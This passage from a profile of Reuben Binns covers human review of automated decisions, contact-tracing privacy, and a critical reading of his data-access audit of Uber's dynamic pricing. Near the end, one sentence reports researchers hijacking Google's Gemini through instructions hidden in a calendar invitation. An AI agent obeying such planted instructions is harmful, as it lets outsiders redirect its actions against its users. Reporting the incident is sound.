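But human discretion also has problems. One clerk may accept the borrower's explanation and another reject it, or a clerk may be more generous to applicants who remind him of himself. Organisations adopted formal rules partly to prevent this. People also defer to machines. Solove and Matsumi (2024) think automated decisions rely too much on whatever is easy to quantify, but they also say that humans often do badly when they review an algorithm's output.

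This objection doesn't refute Binns's argument, which is about what individual justice requires, not how often people achieve it. Poor human reviewers don't make a model better at judging a case on its own merits. But the objection weakens the practical case for review, because a careless reviewer adds cost and inconsistency without providing individual justice. Even careful discretion can conflict with the principle, discussed in Binns's fairness papers, that similar people should get similar results.

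Reviewers also need information that the model lacked. According to *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), every data-driven rule fails some people through no fault of their own, and usually nobody can identify them in advance. If the decision-maker could, it would correct the rule. A reviewer who sees only the data the model used is therefore unlikely to find the exceptions. The person affected may be able to supply what is missing, so a right to human review is much more useful if they can also give their side.

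Rubber-stamping was still a problem years after the posts. The ICO studied more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many said their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO found that humans often had no meaningful involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The employers took part voluntarily, so they may not be typical.

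The UK replaced Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations can now generally make solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Whether the safeguards apply still depends on whether a person really reviews the decision or just rubber-stamps it. In its 2026 draft guidance, the ICO says that designing a system doesn't count as human involvement, because it happens before there are any decisions to influence. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO attributes inadequate review to automation bias and a lack of interpretability, the same two causes Binns and Gallo named in 2019.

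### Contact tracing

When the Covid-19 pandemic began, Binns and his colleagues had to turn their attention to the technologies proposed in response, including contact tracing apps and AI tools for predicting hotspots. A contact tracing app warns people who have been near someone infected. Designers disagreed about how much information a central server needed for this.

In *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020) proposed DP-3T, a system that shares very little data with the server. Each phone broadcasts changing, random-looking codes over Bluetooth and stores the codes it receives from nearby phones. A user who tests positive can upload the codes their phone sent out. Other phones download these codes and compare them with the ones they have stored to work out whether their owners were at risk.

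The server therefore never receives information about who met whom, and the system deletes data after 14 days. But someone with enough Bluetooth receivers could still track an infected user within a small area. The paper lists 34 contributors, including Binns under the University of Oxford, but not what each did.

Apple and Google announced a similar system on 10 April 2020, and the ICO published an opinion on it a week later. The ICO (2026) says it was the first data protection authority to do so. The *Information Commissioner's Opinion* (2020) found that the system appeared to follow the principles of data protection by design. Phones exchanged no account details or locations, and compared codes on the device itself.

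The ICO had reservations about the apps that others might build on this system. An app could collect additional data, and users might wrongly assume that Apple's and Google's protections covered everything it did. The ICO also warned of "scope creep", the gradual expansion of a system beyond its original purpose. It was also unclear what would happen if people withdrew their consent after uploading their codes.

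The opinion also covers DP-3T. The ICO hadn't reviewed DP-3T in technical detail, but said that its similarity to Apple and Google's system gave "further comfort" about both. Binns had a connection to DP-3T as well as to the ICO, but the version of the DP-3T paper that lists him is dated 25 May, five weeks after the opinion, so it doesn't show whether he was already involved in April. He writes that "we" produced the opinion, which leaves his own part in it unclear. Despite this overlap, others could check the ICO's main findings, because it based them on documents that Apple and Google had published.

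### The case for technologists inside regulators

Binns used his account of the fellowship to argue that regulators need technical experts of their own. He thinks powerful new technologies could affect society too much to be left to companies and governments, even well-meaning ones. Regulators have a democratic mandate to insist on safeguards from the start and to prevent the use of systems that don't meet legal requirements. To do this, he says, they need "parity of arms" with companies in technical expertise.

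In his thesis, Binns had questioned whether regulators could properly scrutinise companies' own safeguards. The fellowship gave him practical examples of how an expert could help, such as reading the technical report behind an impact assessment. But he wrote his account of the fellowship partly to encourage other technologists to do this kind of work, and he doesn't discuss what parity with technology companies would cost or how a public body could compete with them for staff. A two-year fellowship is also a limited solution, because the fellow takes much of the expertise away when the post ends. However, Binns helped prepare the ICO's auditors and investigators for AI cases, which gave permanent staff procedures they could keep using after he left.

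## Associate professorship at Oxford and the audit of Uber's pay system, since 2020

Binns became Associate Professor of Human Centred Computing at Oxford on 1 October 2020, according to the university. Kellogg College lists him as an Official Fellow. On 24 October 2025 he announced on Bluesky that he was joining the Responsible Technology Institute as a co-director. The institute studies how to design and deploy digital technologies responsibly. He leads it with its director, Marina Jirotka, according to the university.

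As an associate professor, Binns has studied companies such as Uber that use software to manage drivers and couriers, and how those workers could use their own data to check what the software does to them.

### Data institutions designed by workers

Uber records a lot about its drivers' work but shows each driver little of it. Drivers could learn more by pooling their data, though someone would have to store it, decide who sees it and settle disputes. In *‘You are you and the app. There’s nobody else.’* (2023), Stein, Vizgirda, Binns and seven colleagues asked workers to design an organisation that could do this.

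They ran design sessions with 11 people who drove passengers or delivered food, five in the UK and six in the US. Each worker met a researcher online and saw the 15 categories of data that Uber holds on drivers, including location, speed and messages with customers. The workers first regrouped the data and suggested what they would like to measure. They then combined the data needed for those measures, considered the risks and decided who should have access.

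Most workers wanted to know when and where work paid best, but some wanted other information. One courier wanted records of how long restaurants kept her waiting, because she believed they gave lower priority to orders collected by women.

The workers disagreed about sharing. One would have shared all 15 categories with other workers, while another would have shared two with union representatives and none with colleagues. One would share only with drivers in other areas, and another only with local drivers. Some also saw a reason to keep what they knew to themselves. One courier pointed out that a peak time doesn't last long once everyone starts working it.

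Stein and colleagues concluded that workers need simple tools that different groups can set up in their own way, rather than one central trust. The sessions support the finding that workers disagree but are weaker evidence for this solution. The researchers met people individually so that group pressure wouldn't hide their preferences, but this also meant nobody had to look for a compromise. Each small group would also have less data. The Uber audit that followed depended on one organisation collecting data for hundreds of drivers.

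### From access requests to a dataset

In his doctoral study of the ICO's register, Binns could see only what organisations said they did with data. A data subject access request (DSAR), which relies on people's right to a copy of their own data, can produce the data itself. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues used DSARs to audit Uber without its permission. They knew of no earlier algorithm audit that had used DSARs on this scale.

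The drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, to make the requests and receive the replies. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, about 35 of them data tables. The researchers worked out what the tables meant by comparing them with Uber's guidance and drivers' weekly earnings reports, and by asking drivers and organisers.

They also wrote software to clean the files at Worker Info Exchange, on a dedicated laptop that only a senior member of staff could use. For the audit, another program removed names, email addresses and other sensitive details and replaced each driver's Uber ID with a code. The driver or Worker Info Exchange could trace a code back to a person, but the researchers could not. The final dataset covered more than 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers, with at least 100,000 trips in each year from 2016 to 2024.

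Fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure, in a session led by a researcher and an organiser. One driver recalled receiving £32 of the £64 a passenger had paid. Others suspected that Uber offered fewer jobs to drivers who turned jobs down, so the researchers added acceptance rates to the analysis. They based their measures on concerns like these rather than on the formal fairness metrics Binns had written about earlier.

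The 258 drivers are a small fraction of the roughly 100,000 in the UK. They volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for drivers, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. Binns and colleagues describe their sample as slightly younger than comparable groups. In the sample, 58% were under 40, which is slightly more than the 52% in an earlier study of Uber drivers but far more than the 32% among all London's private hire drivers.

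### From a fixed commission to dynamic pricing

Uber originally calculated UK fares from time and distance and kept a fixed percentage, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it announced dynamic pricing in London, and drivers' accounts suggest the system covered the whole UK by that summer. Uber now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors such as location, time and the chance of a cancellation, and others it doesn't disclose.

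The share of the fare that Uber keeps is its take rate:

take rate = (fare − driver's pay) ÷ fare

In a hypothetical example, if a passenger pays £20 and the driver gets £15, the take rate is 25%. If that commission were fixed, the driver would get £30 from a £40 fare, but with dynamic pricing the driver might get £20.

| Fare | Driver's pay | Uber keeps | Take rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £10 | £0 | 0% |
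| £20 | £15 | £5 | 25% |
| £40 | £20 | £20 | 50% |

The three take rates still average 25%, but Uber keeps £25 of the £70 that passengers paid, or 36%, because it takes its largest percentage from the largest fare.

Binns and colleagues found that Uber's mean take rate stayed at 25%, while the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Only 46% of drivers still kept an average of 75% or more of the fare. The University of Oxford's press release, *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025), reported that commission had risen from around 25% to 29%, which compares the old fixed rate with the new median and leaves out the unchanged mean.

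The study's most secure finding is that take rates now vary. It holds even if the volunteers weren't typical, because they would all have faced a fixed commission under the old system. The exact percentages are less certain. Uber's files contained no trip number linking a fare to a payment, so the researchers matched them by time. They also left out reimbursements for costs such as London's congestion charge, because they couldn't link these payments to particular trips. If the recorded fare included such a charge, Uber's cut would look larger than it was.

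The researchers also calculated how much Uber kept for each hour that drivers spent on trips, before its other costs. It kept £8.47 an hour between January 2020 and February 2022 and £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024, a 38% increase. The year in between is missing because Uber's files temporarily stopped recording what passengers paid. Dynamic pricing may explain only part of the increase. Inflation was high between the two periods, and Binns and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted these figures for it. They also report that Uber charged only 20% until 2021, which lowers the starting figure.

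In the press release, Binns says that "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute". The evidence is a graph that groups trips by Uber's take rate. Trips with a high take rate had higher fares and lower driver pay per minute, but the way a take rate is calculated could produce that pattern by itself.

Four trips of equal length could combine fares of £20 and £40 with driver pay of £10 and £15 in every possible way. Uber's take rate would be highest, at 75%, when the fare is £40 and the pay £10, and lowest, at 25%, when the fare is £20 and the pay £15. A graph of these trips would look much the same, even though pay does not depend on the fare. To test Binns's statement, the researchers would need to group trips by fare and compare drivers' pay.

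### Hourly pay and waiting time

A driver's hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and available for a job, and the UK Supreme Court upheld this view in 2021. Uber still doesn't pay for waiting. From 2020 to 2024, drivers earned an average of £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, which drivers at the session called "the real line" on the graph. Both figures are before paying for fuel, insurance and maintenance.

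Adjusted for inflation, pay fell by both measures in the year after dynamic pricing began.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Tribunal's definition | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

The two rows differ because of waiting time. Dividing the tribunal figure by Uber's suggests that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on jobs in the first year and 53% in the second. Had that share stayed at 60%, hourly pay by the tribunal's definition would have fallen only to about £21.50. So roughly four fifths of the fall reflects longer waits, and the rest reflects lower pay while working. The researchers also measured waiting time directly and found that it increased. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

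This makes it harder to blame the pricing algorithm for the whole fall. Drivers at the session linked the longer waits to recruitment, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers. Binns and colleagues argue that Uber has little reason to prevent an oversupply, since extra drivers make cars easier to find and cost the company almost nothing. But this was equally true when Uber charged a fixed commission. Dynamic pricing could still have contributed, for example if higher fares put passengers off. Comparing the years before and after can't separate these causes, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't isolate dynamic pricing's effect on pay, waiting or predictability.

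### Did pay become more unequal and less predictable?

The researchers tracked the 114 drivers who had data for every month from a year before the change to a year after it. After the change, 93 of them earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Their average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. This 8% drop is smaller than the 14% drop across all drivers, although Binns and colleagues call it larger. They may have adjusted only one of the comparisons for inflation.

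The researchers also report that the two groups of drivers had similar pay before the change and that their pay diverged afterwards. This is weak evidence of rising inequality, because the researchers had grouped the drivers by whether their pay rose or fell, and the pay of such groups will nearly always diverge, even if the changes are random. Comparing the spread of pay across all 114 drivers in each year would be a better test. The researchers found no clear difference in experience or hours between the two groups, but the drivers whose pay rose accepted somewhat more of the jobs they were offered.

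For predictability, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in another year. The model had more than 60 facts about each trip, including distance, duration and time of day. They scored it with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from average pay)

A perfect model scores 1, one that does only as well as always guessing the average scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

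| Trained on | Predicting 2022 | Predicting 2023 | Predicting 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same year | 0.861 | 0.858 | 0.891 |
| Previous year | 0.837 | −54.023 | 0.886 |
| 2019 | 0.397 | −0.739 | 0.833 |
| 2017 | 0.781 | 0.787 | 0.828 |

The model trained on trips from 2022 failed completely on trips from 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that what drivers had learned over the years about which trips paid well may no longer have helped them. They add that drivers could gradually relearn the system, since models trained on trips under dynamic pricing did well.

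But the scores don't show a clear divide between old and new pay. The researchers say that data from before 2022 consistently predicted 2023 and 2024 badly, but the model trained on 2017 did well on both years, and the one trained on 2019 did well on 2024. If dynamic pricing had made old patterns useless, these models should have failed too. Something else may have made the 2022 model less accurate, such as the change that year in how Uber's files recorded fares. The finding on predictability is therefore the least certain of the audit's main findings. Drivers may still be right that they can't tell what they will earn, since they don't have a model with 60 facts about every trip.

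### Uber's response and the later use of the audit

Uber said that it did "not recognise the figures" and called some claims "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It said that drivers see what they will earn before accepting a trip and get a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber received, and that its average weekly share had been stable for several years. In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber said that UK drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, more than in the same period a year earlier.

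Uber's figure for total earnings doesn't contradict the audit, because the total can rise with the number of drivers while each earns less per hour. Its claim about a stable average is also compatible with the audit. Binns and colleagues had already agreed in the paper that the mean is unchanged, but said it doesn't show the variation between trips or Uber's larger cut of expensive ones. The weekly breakdown, which Uber introduced around the end of 2024, doesn't show drivers Uber's share of each fare.

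Uber and the researchers also calculate the take rate differently. Uber subtracts passenger discounts and third-party fees from its share. The researchers don't subtract discounts, because they think the full price shows what Uber considers the trip to be worth. So a £2 discount on a £20 fare lowers Uber's figure but not the researchers'.

The BBC reported that Worker Info Exchange had commissioned the study, but the paper describes the non-profit as a partner and credits an Oxford Martin School project with supporting the work. The partnership still matters when judging the audit, because Worker Info Exchange wants a ban on dynamic pay and the researchers also hoped to help bring about justice for gig workers. They published their code and data, so others can check the analysis.

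Some claims that circulated with the audit go beyond its findings. TaxiPoint reported that many drivers earn less than the minimum wage after expenses, but the paper does not calculate those expenses. It also reported Worker Info Exchange's estimate that UK drivers had lost $1.6 billion in a year, which relies on a rise in Uber's commission worldwide. An OECD database lists the algorithm as an "AI incident" in *Uber's AI Pricing Algorithm Increases Fares and Cuts Driver Pay, Studies Find* (2025), on the grounds that it directly caused higher fares and lower earnings, which the audit's design can't establish.

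The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British trade unions, used the audit as its main UK evidence in an April 2026 report. In *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp combines the audit with accounts from 11 workers. One driver described a 240-mile return job between Heathrow and Birmingham that paid £90. Another, who had recently had a heart attack, said he had been carrying the stress of Uber on his shoulders.

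Sharp says that dynamic pay "systematically redistributes value from workers to platforms" and that predictability "collapsed". Both claims are stronger than the evidence allows. He also says Uber appears to personalise pay, but the audit didn't compare what different drivers were offered for the same job. In his report, he calls for reform of employment status, collective data rights for unions and an end to dynamic pay.

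The audit gives good support to the demand for data rights. Binns and colleagues say that getting companies to answer access requests often takes complaints to regulators and help from lawyers, and that few researchers could manage it without an organisation like Worker Info Exchange. They suggest that laws or collective agreements should also require platforms to publish data, and point to a Colorado law that lets drivers see the fare, distance and direction before accepting a ride.

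### Generative AI

*Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) compares two legal remedies for false statements that AI systems produce about real people. Libel law could help, but it differs between countries and focuses on compensation rather than preventing further falsehoods. Data protection law may offer more, because it gives people rights to have data about them corrected or erased.

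It isn't yet clear how well developers can comply with such requests, since a language model has no separate, editable file on each person. Both remedies also rely on individuals to complain. Binns and Edwards therefore suggest that society may need a broader way to protect its shared information from generative AI.

His other recent statements on AI are mostly short posts on Bluesky. In August 2025, after security researchers hijacked Google's Gemini with instructions hidden in a calendar invitation, he compared AI agents to simple "if this, then that" rules, "except you never know quite what this might be". Later that month he said that using one language model to evaluate another had "always felt dodgy".

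In September he said he was concerned about the threat generative AI poses to academic research and learning, and recommended a paper arguing that universities should not adopt it uncritically. In October he said that building data centres to expand Britain's AI sector was "like trying to grow the university sector by building paper factories".

In another post that September, Binns wrote that "human centered", a term in his own job title, originally described a movement of workers who wanted to take control of technology and use it for socially useful purposes instead of capitalist and military ones. He gave the example of the Lucas Plan, a 1970s proposal by employees of the British manufacturer Lucas Aerospace to make products such as medical equipment instead of weapons.
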